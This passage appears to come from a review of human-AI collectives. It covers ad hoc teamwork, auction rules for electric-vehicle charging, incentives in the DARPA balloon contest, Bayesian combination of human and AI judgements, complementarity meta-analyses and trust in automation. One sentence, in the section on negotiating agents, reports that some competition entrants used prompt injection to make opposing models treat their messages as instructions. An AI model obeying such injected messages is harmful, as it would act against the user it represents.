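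The game also left out much of what makes teaming hard in a real disaster. It lasted half an hour, which is too short to show how a team copes with a 12-hour shift. Nobody risked injury by accepting a bad instruction. The planner had data on every player's role and every target's requirements, and the researchers assumed that sensors were already in place to track the cloud. These simplifications probably made the planner look better than it would in the field, where it might have no record of a volunteer's arrival or skills.

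### Working with unfamiliar partners

In 2010, Peter Stone and colleagues posed this last problem as a challenge for the field and called it ad hoc teamwork. An agent has to cooperate with partners it has never met, with no chance to agree beforehand on a plan or a way of communicating. Their example is a cyclist who has a serious fall in a park. Several strangers run to help, but they don't know who has a phone or who can give first aid, and they may not speak the same language.

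Coalition formation aims to find the team that is best for the whole group. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent usually has no control over who is on its team and must still be useful to it. Stone and colleagues proposed comparing two agents by repeatedly drawing a task and a competent team at random, removing one member and trying each agent in its place. The better agent is the one whose teams score higher overall, so an agent that does brilliantly with one familiar partner and badly with everyone else would lose.

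A common method is to give the agent a set of models of how partners might behave and have it work out which one fits. Suppose a drone joins a responder who might be searching street by street or going straight to the nearest reported casualty. The drone starts by treating these as equally likely. The responder then skips a street to reach a casualty, a move that has a probability of 0.8 under the casualty model and 0.2 under the street model. The probability that the casualty model is correct rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. After a second move of the same kind, it rises to about 0.94, and the drone could fly ahead to the next casualty.

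However, the responder may be doing neither. If she is checking on her relatives, the drone could become very confident in a wrong model, so it also needs a way to notice when none of its models fits well.

Learning by practice raises a similar difficulty. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by putting onions in a pot, waiting for the soup to cook, and serving it. They trained some agents by self-play, where an agent practises with copies of itself. These agents scored highly together but did much worse with people. In a narrow kitchen, an agent may wait for its partner to step aside because its copy always did, while the person waits for the agent to move.

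Agents trained with a model of human play, built from recordings of people, did better with human partners. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind removed the need for recordings by training an agent with a varied population of artificial partners, including early versions that still played badly. People scored higher with this agent than with one trained by ordinary self-play, and preferred it as a partner.

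In 2025, Tobias Gessler and colleagues argued that self-play agents fail with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked mainly because those partners lead them into situations they never met in training. When the researchers added such situations to the training, agents trained separately could work together. They concluded that the original game is a poor test of coordination with unfamiliar partners, and built a harder version in which the players have different information.

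Kunal Jha and colleagues, also in 2025, varied the kitchens instead of the partners, training each agent with a single partner across an enormous number of computer-generated layouts. In tests with real people, these agents did better than those trained by competing methods. One explanation is that an agent cannot memorise a routine for every kitchen, so it has to learn habits that work almost anywhere, such as keeping out of the other cook's way. This is encouraging for collectives, where the place and the task change as often as the partners do, but a kitchen on a small grid is far simpler than a collapsed building.

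Unlike the Overcooked agents, agents built on language models can ask a new partner what the partner is doing. The lack of improvement in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle study suggests that they don't necessarily use this advantage well.

The Overcooked experiments also gave both cooks the same score for every soup. They didn't test partners with different goals, such as a volunteer who will search only his own street.

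## Giving people and agents reasons to cooperate

Unlike the two cooks in Overcooked, who always share a goal, the members of an open collective often want different things. Nobody can order them to help, and their goodwill can run out. In the disaster scenario that Jennings and colleagues describe, residents become less willing to help after a few days, and those who still help work only in their own areas, so some districts get too little attention.

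The coordinators could give fuel vouchers to volunteers who sign up friends, pay double for work in other districts, or raise the reputation of people whose reports of urgency match those of the professionals. These rewards appeal to different motives. People with extrinsic motives act for money, vouchers or tax benefits. People with social motives care how they look to others, and may work for a public award or a leaderboard ranking. People with intrinsic motives act because they enjoy the work or believe in the cause.

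Motives can interfere with each other. In a 2009 experiment by Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier, people earned donations for a charity by pressing keys. Also paying the participants themselves made them work harder in private, but it had little effect when others would learn what they had done, perhaps because the payment made them look less generous. Each motive also has its own weakness. Jennings and colleagues note that amateur scientists on the website Zooniverse often choose the tasks they enjoy over the ones the project needs most, while some paid workers on Mechanical Turk rush through as many tasks as they can with minimal effort.

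### Rules that make honesty pay

Mechanism design means choosing rules so that self-interested members produce a good joint outcome. This is difficult mainly because the designer needs information that only the members have, such as how much they want something, and they may lie about it.

Suppose three car owners want the last charging slot of the evening. It is worth £6 to Priya, £4 to Omar and £3 to Lena. If the slot goes to whoever says they need it most, all three can say that they do. If the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid, Priya should bid just enough to beat Omar. But she has to guess his bid, and if she guesses too low, he gets the slot.

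Under a better rule, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If everyone bids honestly, Priya pays £4 for a slot worth £6 to her. Bidding £5 or £10 wouldn't change her price, and she would lose the slot if she bid below £4. Omar could win only by bidding more than £6, and he would then pay £6 for something worth £4 to him. Lena would lose £3 the same way. Bidding honestly is each owner's best choice whatever the others bid, which economists call a dominant strategy.

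*Mechanism Design for Efficient Online and Offline Allocation of Electric Vehicles* (2020) lists several properties to check in such a mechanism. The second-price rule is truthful, individually rational (no honest bidder ends up worse off for taking part) and efficient (the slot goes to the person who values it most). But the owners' payments do not balance, because £4 leaves the group. If the £4 were shared equally among them, the rule would no longer be truthful, since Omar could bid £5.90 to increase his own share. The rule also doesn't stop owners from colluding. If Omar agreed not to bid, Priya would pay only £3 and could give him part of the saving.

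### Cars that come and go

Real cars arrive at different times, and the software has to allocate electricity before it knows who will turn up later. Owners can lie about when their cars are available as well as how much they value the electricity. Suppose a station has one charging slot at six o'clock and another at seven. Priya is there for both, Omar leaves at seven, and Lena arrives at seven. If the station holds a separate second-price auction for each slot, Priya wins the first and pays £4. But if she plugs in an hour late, she competes only with Lena and wins the second slot for £3.

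The station can remove this temptation by charging Priya the lowest bid that would have won her a slot at any time during her stay. That price is £3, because with a bid of £3.50 she would have lost to Omar at six but beaten Lena at seven. She therefore gains nothing by arriving late. However, the station can't calculate the price until it has seen the later bids, and it still has to assign the first slot without knowing them. Priya and Lena get the slots, for a total value of £9, although giving Omar the first slot and Priya the second would have been worth £10.

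Robu and colleagues (2013), in *An Online Mechanism for Multi-Unit Demand*, extend this approach to car owners who want several units of electricity, each worth less to them than the one before. If the station always serves the highest bidder, these owners can gain by misreporting what they want. To prevent this, the mechanism sometimes cancels an allocation, even if this leaves electricity unused. It can do so immediately or when the car leaves. Waiting gives better results in the worst case, but the station may then have to take electricity back out of a battery.

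In simulations using data from a British trial of plug-in hybrids, Robu and colleagues found that the mechanism outperformed fixed prices and could support 50% more vehicles than random allocation at the same fuel cost. These results assume that owners respond to the mechanism as the theory predicts.

Later designs deal with other kinds of uncertainty. *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations* (2025) lets owners bid a day ahead and again once the uncertainty is resolved, then adds up the payments from both rounds.

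### Ten red balloons

A nationwide search has to reach people who have never heard of it, unlike an auction, where the bidders already know there is something to bid for. On 5 December 2009, DARPA moored ten red weather balloons, each eight feet across, at undisclosed public places in the United States. It offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all.

The team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) heard about the contest only a few days beforehand. It set aside $4,000 for each balloon and promised half to the finder, half as much again to whoever had recruited the finder, and so on up the chain. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* (Tang and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which Alice recruits Bob, Bob recruits Carol, and Carol recruits Dave, who finds a balloon:

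| Person | Reward |
|---|---|
| Dave, who found the balloon | $2,000 |
| Carol, who recruited Dave | $1,000 |
| Bob, who recruited Carol | $500 |
| Alice, who recruited Bob | $250 |
| Total | $3,750 |

The remaining $250 went to charity. The team could never overspend, because a chain of r people costs $4,000 × (1 − 1/2ʳ), which is less than $4,000 for any r.

If the team had offered all $4,000 to the finder, each new recruit would have been a competitor, so members would have had a reason not to tell others. The halving rewards also gave people outside the United States a reason to join, since they might know someone who could see a balloon. About a third of the tweets that spread word of the team came from abroad.

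Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010) show in *Time Critical Social Mobilization* that recruiting can pay even when recruits compete with their recruiters. Suppose three people are searching, each is equally likely to find the balloon, and two of them each have one friend they could recruit. If neither recruits, each can expect a third of $2,000, or $667. If one recruits, she can expect a quarter of $2,000 plus a quarter of $1,000, or $750, while the other's expectation falls to $500. If both recruit, each can expect $600. Each does better by recruiting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither recruited. The team benefits from their rivalry because it gets five searchers instead of three.

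The MIT team recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours and found all ten balloons in 8 hours and 52 minutes. The largest group that grew from one person had 602 members. On average, though, each member recruited fewer than one other person, so recruitment chains tended to die out, and the team depended on hundreds of separate starting points.

The result is weaker evidence for the reward scheme than it first appears. A rival team from the Georgia Tech Research Institute promised to give all its winnings to charity. It recruited around 1,400 people over three weeks and found nine balloons in about the same time as MIT. Some of MIT's finders joined only after the contest had started, just before they reported a balloon, so they had probably come across it by chance and then looked for a team that would pay them. If so, the money gave them a reason to report to MIT, but the chain of recruiters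 had little to do with the discovery.

### Why defibrillators were different

The MyHeartMap Challenge asked people to photograph Philadelphia's defibrillators, the devices that restart a heart. It offered $10,000 to whoever found the most in six weeks, and $50 for being the first to photograph certain secretly chosen devices, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *MyHeartMap Challenge* page. A team that included some of the balloon winners tried to repeat their earlier success with much the same rewards, but few people volunteered.

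Jennings and colleagues point to the difference in motives. Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2020), in *Impossible by Conventional Means*, conclude instead that social media needs help from the mass media. The balloon contest offers some support for this, since visits to DARPA's website rose from about 1,000 a day to 20,000 in the last week, after a *New York Times* article. But MyHeartMap's organisers also advertised in print and on the radio, so a lack of publicity can't easily explain the result.

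The size of the rewards may explain more. If a team needed 500 defibrillators to win $10,000, each would be worth $20. Under the halving rule, the finder would get $10 and the recruiter $5, and only if the team won. A balloon finder could expect $2,000 for one lucky sighting. The work also differed, because finding defibrillators meant going into building after building.

The contest did reasonably well. Cardiovascular Business, a trade publication, reported that 313 individuals or teams registered and found 1,429 defibrillators, 44% of them in places that neither the researchers nor the manufacturers knew about. Most participants said they wanted to contribute to an important cause, and more than half also mentioned fun. The two winners, both individuals, each found over 400 devices on foot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Penn announces winners in defibrillator contest* (2012),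 and each received $9,000. A few determined people were more useful than a large network for steady work within one city.

### Paying people to check

Most of the balloon sightings reported to the MIT team were false, some by mistake and others through sabotage. Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues (2012), in *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing*, count 124 false reports out of 186, while Tang and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40 out of more than 200 were accurate.

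The team filtered the balloon reports by hand. Several honest people reporting the same balloon described its location in slightly different ways, whereas repeated false reports tended to be identical. One report of a balloon in Florida came from an internet address near Los Angeles. Faked photographs usually lacked the DARPA banner and the official holding the balloon, details that DARPA had not announced in advance.

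Naroditskiy and colleagues ask whether recruiters could check their recruits' reports instead. In their model, a recruiter can pay a small cost to check a report before passing it on, and pays a penalty for passing on a false one. Checking is worthwhile if it costs less than the penalty multiplied by the probability that the report is false. If a check costs $10 and two-thirds of reports are false, as in the balloon contest, the penalty must be more than $15. If only one report in ten is false, it must be more than $100.

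The reward must also be large enough to make the recruiter's effort worthwhile. Suppose the finder passes back a share x of the reward, and the recruiter passes back the same share of what she receives. She keeps x(1 − x) of the total, which is largest when x is one half. Naroditskiy and colleagues prove that halving, which the MIT team had chosen without this proof, is the cheapest arrangement of this type even if the shares can vary along the chain.

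The model treats false reports as mistakes that no incentive can prevent, and assumes that a check always reveals the truth. It does not cover saboteurs, who might recruit each other and approve each other's lies. Rutherford and colleagues describe attacks on later contests, including one in which someone impersonated the winning team on social media. A disaster-relief charity would also find it hard to fine its volunteers. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) proposes a hierarchy in which workers check each other's answers, so the supervisor's workload stays constant as the group grows.

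The halving scheme also has a loophole. If Dave invents a cousin, recruits her and reports the balloon in her name, he collects $3,000 instead of $2,000, and Carol's share falls to $500. With enough invented relatives, he could take nearly all of the $4,000. Pickard and colleagues found no successful case of this in their data, but the contest may have ended before anyone thought of it.

### Learning what an owner wants

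Few electric car owners would want to bid for electricity every evening. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest giving each person an agent that learns their preferences and deals with other systems for them. The agent could observe when the owner usually leaves and how much energy the car uses, then buy electricity accordingly. One technique for learning preferences, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goals that would explain what people do.

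An agent can't learn all of a person's preferences by observation, because someone who leaves at eight every morning may or may not mind leaving at nine. The agent can ask, but as with LookOut, it should do so only when the expected benefit outweighs the bother.

Suppose a charging slot costs £2, and a full battery is worth £6 to Priya if she has a long drive tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance of a long drive, buying the slot without asking her is worth 0.5 × £6 − £2 = £1 on average. If it asks first, it buys only when she needs the charge, which is worth 0.5 × (£6 − £2) = £2 on average. Asking therefore adds £1, so if Priya would pay 50p to avoid the bother of being asked, the agent should still ask.

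At 90% certainty, buying without asking is worth £3.40 and asking first is worth £3.60. The extra 20p is too little to justify interrupting her, so the agent should buy without asking. But if her answer would also settle the next three Thursdays, the question is worth 80p in total, and asking makes sense again. An agent should therefore ask more questions early on, when it can use the answers for longest. To reduce the number of early questions, Ramchurn and colleagues suggest that agents of family members or friends could share what they have learned.

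They cite two field studies that tested such agents in people's homes. In *Save Money or Feel Cozy?*, Shann and colleagues (2017) gave 30 people in Britain a smart thermostat for 30 days. Electricity prices changed during the day, and the thermostat learned how much comfort each person would give up to save money. The amount varied widely between people, but overall their settings reduced average energy use at peak times by 38%. Users also found the learning versions easier to use than one that did not learn.

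Alan and colleagues (2016), in *Tariff Agent*, report two trials of software that switched households between energy tariffs. Users could have it only make suggestions, act with some oversight, or act alone, and could change this setting at any time. This flexibility helped keep users engaged even though the agent sometimes made poor decisions, and they tended to take responsibility for bad results. That tendency benefits the designer, but it could lead people to blame themselves for the software's mistakes.

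### People who don't fit the theory

The second-price rule encourages honest bids only if people see that honesty is their best strategy. In laboratory auctions in the 1980s, John Kagel and his colleagues found that people tended to bid more than the item was worth to them under this rule. People soon learned the right strategy when the price rose openly until only one bidder remained, even though the incentives were the same. Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people often settle for an option that is good enough instead of working out the best one. Designers should therefore prefer rules whose best strategy is obvious.

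People's choices also depend on how the options are worded. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When they described one response as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same response as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. An agent that asks its owner about a risky plan may get a different answer depending on how it phrases the question.

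People may also gain by being dishonest when the system learns from their choices. Suppose a charging station offers Priya a slot at £4 each night and cuts the price to £2 for good if she refuses once. The slot is worth £6 to her, so accepting for five nights gains her £10. Refusing on the first night gains her nothing that night but £4 on each of the other four, or £16 in total. Kareem Amin and colleagues showed in 2013 that a seller can still learn a good price if buyers care less about future savings than present ones, but not if they value both equally.

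Truthful mechanisms also require people to reveal a lot. The station can work out from a departure time when a house will be empty. Once the operator has seen Priya's bid of £6, it could invent a rival bid of £5.90, or remember the figure and raise her price next week. Keeping her detailed history on her own device, as Ramchurn and colleagues suggest, protects her routine but doesn't hide her bid.

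### Language models that bargain

An agent can apply a bidding strategy without the mistakes people make, but agents built on language models have weaknesses of their own. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, then had the agents hold more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used prompt injection, which means writing messages that the other side's model would treat as instructions but a human negotiator would ignore.

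*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which agents for customers deal with agents for businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search for businesses worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good offer. In the story of Alice and Bob, Bob made the same mistake when he took the first coffee shop on the list.

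In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues had language models negotiate over consumer goods on behalf of buyers and sellers. Different models got significantly different deals for their users, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. Newer models have since replaced those used in all three studies, so the particular failures may be out of date, but some people could still get worse deals than others as long as some can afford better agents.

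The choice of rules can reduce that advantage. In open bargaining, an agent that reveals its owner's limit will probably pay close to it. In a second-price auction with an honest operator, an agent's best strategy is to bid what the slot is worth to its owner, so Priya would gain nothing by paying for a more skilful agent.

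## Combining human and machine judgements

Good incentives discourage people from lying, but honest people still make mistakes. A resident may report a collapsed house that turns out to be a shed, and software that scans drone pictures may miss a house that has collapsed. A coordinator who receives both judgements has to decide what to believe.

Researchers use the term complementarity when people and AI together do better than either does alone. Suppose an operator classifies 80% of photographs correctly, the software classifies 90% correctly, and the operator reaches 87% with the software's help. The software has improved the operator's work, but this is not complementarity because the software alone is more accurate.

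### What complementarity requires

People and machines can correct each other only if they make different mistakes. They also need a way to tell whose judgement to use when they disagree, which is usually the harder condition to meet.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much people could add to AI models on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. Three people answered each question without help, and the most common answer counted as theirs. This is how they compared with Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic:

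| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. A selector that always picked the right answer when either the people or Sonnet gave it would have scored 78.0%.

Real selectors make errors, though. Either Sonnet or the people, but not both, were right on 28.2% of the questions, and Sonnet was right on 55% of those. A rule for choosing between them therefore has to choose correctly on more than 55% of those questions to improve on Sonnet alone. Choosing by coin toss would give a total score of 63.9%, which is lower than Sonnet's score alone.

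### Combining reports with Bayes' rule

Instead of choosing one judgement and discarding the other, software can use both and weight each by its source's record. A confusion matrix sets out that record by listing how often the source gives each answer in each true situation. Here are hypothetical matrices for reports from the public and for a trained responder who goes to look:

| True situation | Public reports it | Public does not | Responder confirms | Responder denies |
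|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 90% | 10% | 95% | 5% |
| No emergency | 30% | 70% | 5% | 95% |

A single accuracy figure would hide the fact that the public rarely misses an emergency but raises many false alarms.

Suppose 20 of every 100 places have an emergency. The public reports 18 of these, but also reports 24 of the 80 places that have none. Only 18 of the 42 reports are correct, so one report raises the probability of an emergency from 0.2 to about 0.43. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation as a formula:

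0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

This result becomes the starting point for the next piece of evidence. If the responder confirms the emergency, the probability rises to about 0.93:

0.43 × 0.95 / (0.43 × 0.95 + 0.57 × 0.05) ≈ 0.93

If the responder finds nothing, it falls to about 0.04.

Each source's contribution is easier to see in odds. The odds of an emergency start at 1 to 4. The public's report multiplies them by 3 (0.9/0.3) and the responder's confirmation by 19 (0.95/0.05), which makes them about 14 to 1. A source that raises the alarm equally often whether or not there is an emergency has a factor of 1, so the software can ignore it. A source that is wrong 90% of the time is still very useful, as long as the software is set to infer the opposite of what it reports.

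The same arithmetic shows when people should overrule a machine. Suppose the software is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and each person on 70%, and both answers are equally likely at the start. The software's answer has a factor of 9 and a person's has a factor of about 2.3. One person who disagrees should not change the decision, and neither should two, whose factors multiply to 5.4. But three people who all disagree with the software have a combined factor of 12.7, so the coordinator should believe them. (This assumes that the coordinator knows only their average records. One person who has just walked through the building may deserve more weight than all the others.)

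Multiplying the factors is valid only if the sources make their mistakes independently. Three independent public reports would raise the probability of an emergency from 0.2 to 0.87. If two of them only repeat what the third person posted online, they add no evidence, and the probability should still be 0.43. Software that can't detect the copying might send out a crew because of one rumour.

### Learning which sources to believe

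Filling in a confusion matrix directly requires someone who knows the right answers, and during a disaster there may be no such person. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate several observers' error rates without those answers, using the pattern of agreement among the observers.

Suppose three volunteers label the same photographs as damaged or undamaged. Ana and Bo agree on 82% of them, but each agrees with Cal on only 58%. If they make mistakes independently, each is right more often than wrong, and none leans towards either answer, then the only accuracies that fit are 90% for Ana and Bo and 60% for Cal. Ana and Bo would both be right on 81% of the photographs and both wrong on 1%, which gives the 82%. With more sources and answers, the software starts with a rough guess at the right labels. It then alternates between using the labels to estimate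 each source's matrix and using the matrices to improve the labels, until the results settle.

Bayesian classifier combination, which Hyun-Chul Kim and Zoubin Ghahramani described in 2012, also tracks the uncertainty in the matrices themselves. For example, the software might treat every newcomer as if they had already given two right answers and one wrong one, an estimated accuracy of 67%. One more right answer raises this to only 75%, whereas 90 right answers out of 100 raise it to 89%. This suits a collective in which many volunteers send one or two reports and then leave.

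CrowdScanner, the part of HAC-ER that turns public reports into a heat map, learns how reliable each source is without known answers to check against. It also interpolates between places, so reports of damage on two streets raise its estimate of the likelihood of damage on the street between them, even if nobody has reported from there. This helps a coordinator decide where to look next, but it can mislead when, for example, a well-built school stands among collapsed houses.

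Ramchurn and colleagues compared each part of HAC-ER with a standard baseline. During a disaster, though, a heat map is hard to check because nobody has a complete record of the damage. Coordinators can still check whether more labels would change the map. Suppose volunteers label 600 reports, and the damage probabilities the software estimates from the first 400 are all within 0.1 of those it estimates from all 600. The coordinators could then have had nearly the same map with a third less labelling.

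However, the test compared the map with another model output, not with a record of what had happened in each place. It shows that the map had nearly stopped changing, but the map could still be wrong. If many residents exaggerated their needs, as some did when reporting through Ushahidi, the maps from 439 and 675 labels would probably share the error. Even a gap of 0.1 could matter if the coordinators send a crew to every place above a fixed threshold.

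### What experiments have found on average

In Bayesian combination, software weighs the human and machine judgements, but in most experiments a person sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and most of the AI systems were not generative. For their follow-up on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they built a set of AI agents that find new studies and update the analysis.

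Both analyses report their results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A positive value means the combination did better.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

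AI clearly helped people in both periods, but on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The margins of error overlap widely, so the figure of −0.35 doesn't show that the problem has grown. That figure shrank to −0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out 8 unusual experiments of the 54 behind it.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. In the 2024 analysis, the combination fell short in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), but did slightly better in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image (+0.19). With only 34 effect sizes for creation tasks, the analysis could not rule out a true gain of zero, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts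 that AI does well.

Whether people or AI were better at the task mattered even more. When people alone were better than AI alone, the combination did better than either (+0.46). When AI was better, the combination did worse than AI alone (−0.54).

One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design. They asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds in photographs, and gave them advice from software that was right 73% of the time on each task:

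| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. This is plausible, but the bird result also depends on people and software making different mistakes. On the hotel reviews, people did little better than chance, so they had little to contribute even if they knew when to trust the software.

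### How far the averages apply

These averages describe the arrangements that researchers chose to test. In the 2024 analysis, about 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22), but three experiments are far too few to establish that dividing the work is better. Both analyses leave out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, because those tasks have no solo score for comparison. HAC-ER's drone searches might fall into this group.

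In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the task. This fits the advice to give each side the work it does best. However, they call this part of the analysis exploratory. They tested many features separately without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

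The comparison also tends to make the combination look somewhat worse than it should, especially in small experiments. Researchers identify the better performer after seeing the scores, but a manager has to guess beforehand. And because each score is partly luck, taking the higher of the two tends to overstate how good the better performer is.

One weakness of the follow-up is that AI agents screened the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A separate agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions it checked and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full paper. It found no incorrect figures in the 30 papers whose data it checked. These results are reassuring, but the checks were small and the two models could share some errors. The follow-up also covers only peer-reviewed papers, so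 the AI systems in the experiments tend to be older than those people use now.

Individual combinations can still succeed even though the average is −0.35. In a stock-management experiment, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared three arrangements: people using recommendations from a conventional planning algorithm, a language model using the same recommendations, and people making the final decisions with advice from the language model. Across three stock-keeping problems, the people advised by the language model scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the better of the other two arrangements (0.484).

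This is a decision task with a person in charge, the type of arrangement that did poorly on average in 2024. The gain is very unlikely to be due to which people happened to take part. But there were only three problems, and the statistical test did not account for how the result might change with different ones.

### Mixed groups of physicians and language models

Some of the best evidence for complementarity comes from a study in which the people never saw the AI's answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger et al., 2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. Physicians had given 40,762 answers, each one diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

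The software first matched each answer to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary so that it could recognise different wordings of the same diagnosis. It then gave a diagnosis 1 point if it came first on a list, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on, and multiplied the points by a weight for the accuracy of the source. Each model had its own weight, but all the physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases. A confusion matrix would have been impractical because the vocabulary has more than 83,000 disorders, so the matrix would need almost seven billion entries.

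Suppose two physicians have a weight of 1 and a language model has a weight of 1.2:

| Source | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Physician A | Pericarditis (1) | Pulmonary embolism (0.5) |
| Physician B | Asthma (1) | Pulmonary embolism (0.5) |
| Language model | Pneumonia (1.2) | Pulmonary embolism (0.6) |

Pulmonary embolism has the highest score, 1.6 points, although nobody put it first. With so many possible diagnoses, members tend to make different mistakes, while the right answer gets points from several lists. A group can therefore find an answer that no selector could have reached by picking one member's first choice.

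Four of the five models did better than the average physician. Even so, adding one physician's answers improved every model's results. Adding a model also helped physicians in nearly all groups, and adding one of the two best models helped more than adding another physician. Mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models.

Zöller and colleagues attribute this to physicians and models making different errors. Each model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases. Individual physicians listed it in 30% to 38% of the cases a model had missed, and often put it first. Groups of five physicians found it in 55% to 65% of those cases. Models agreed with each other more than with the physicians, particularly when the models were wrong, so a second model was less likely than a physician to supply the missing answer.

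The result may not carry over fully to hospitals. An editorial board selected the cases and may have left out very common and very rare ones, and the physicians answered questions on a website without a patient in front of them. Zöller and colleagues think the gains are probably an upper limit for clinical practice. Two authors also founded the platform and have a financial interest in it. The software combined the answers after everyone had given them, so the study doesn't show what a physician would do after seeing the group's list.

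### Do people still add accuracy as models improve?

All five models in the medical study are now well behind the best available, and the physicians improved the strongest of the five the least. This is to be expected, because people can correct only the mistakes a model makes. On a set of factual questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 98.3% of the time and groups of people were right 81.7% of the time. Even if people had corrected every one of the model's mistakes, its accuracy would have risen by only 1.7 percentage points.

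Xu and colleagues therefore left those questions out of their main test, which covered reading long texts, science, reasoning and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% on this test and people scored 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of all the questions. The best method for choosing between their answers by confidence scored 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the model alone.

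That gain is too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. The method failed partly because the model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence predicted which of its answers were right no better than chance. The human participants were recruited online from the general public, and experts might have added much more on the science questions.

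Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which models still made many mistakes, which left more room for improvement. They tried 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures, with several rules for choosing between the answers. Even when they used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, which overstates how well the rules work, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better source. Some combinations gained, but most gains were far below the 12.7 points that a perfect selector could have added to Sonnet's score.

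Still, Sonnet and Google's Gemini tended to fail on the same questions (a correlation of 0.60) more than a model and a group of people did (0.41). A perfect selector would have reached 74.9% with the two models and 78% to 79% with either model and the people. This gives designers a reason to get a second opinion from people rather than from another model, provided there is a good way to use people's answers.

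Showing people the model's suggestions may reduce this advantage. When Sonnet was wrong, groups answering without suggestions were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups who had seen up to three of its candidate answers. The groups who had seen suggestions did better when Sonnet was right, so overall accuracy was similar (62.5% and 61.7%). Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison does not establish that the suggestions caused the difference. If they did, a coordinator who wants people to catch the model's mistakes should collect their judgements before showing them its answer.

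## Trust and reliance

People can make the mistake of accepting a machine's answer too readily or of dismissing it. Lee and See (2004) describe both mistakes in *Trust in automation*. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators instead rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

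### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or accepting a suggested plan. Trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever a person trusts. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, show that people can trust someone who is not trustworthy, using the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualifications. Her patients probably trusted her because they had no way of knowing she was unqualified.

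Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on, or may be so overloaded that they leave work to a system they distrust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so self-reported reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in behavior. Designers who want to know whether people follow a machine need to observe them rather than depend on questionnaires.

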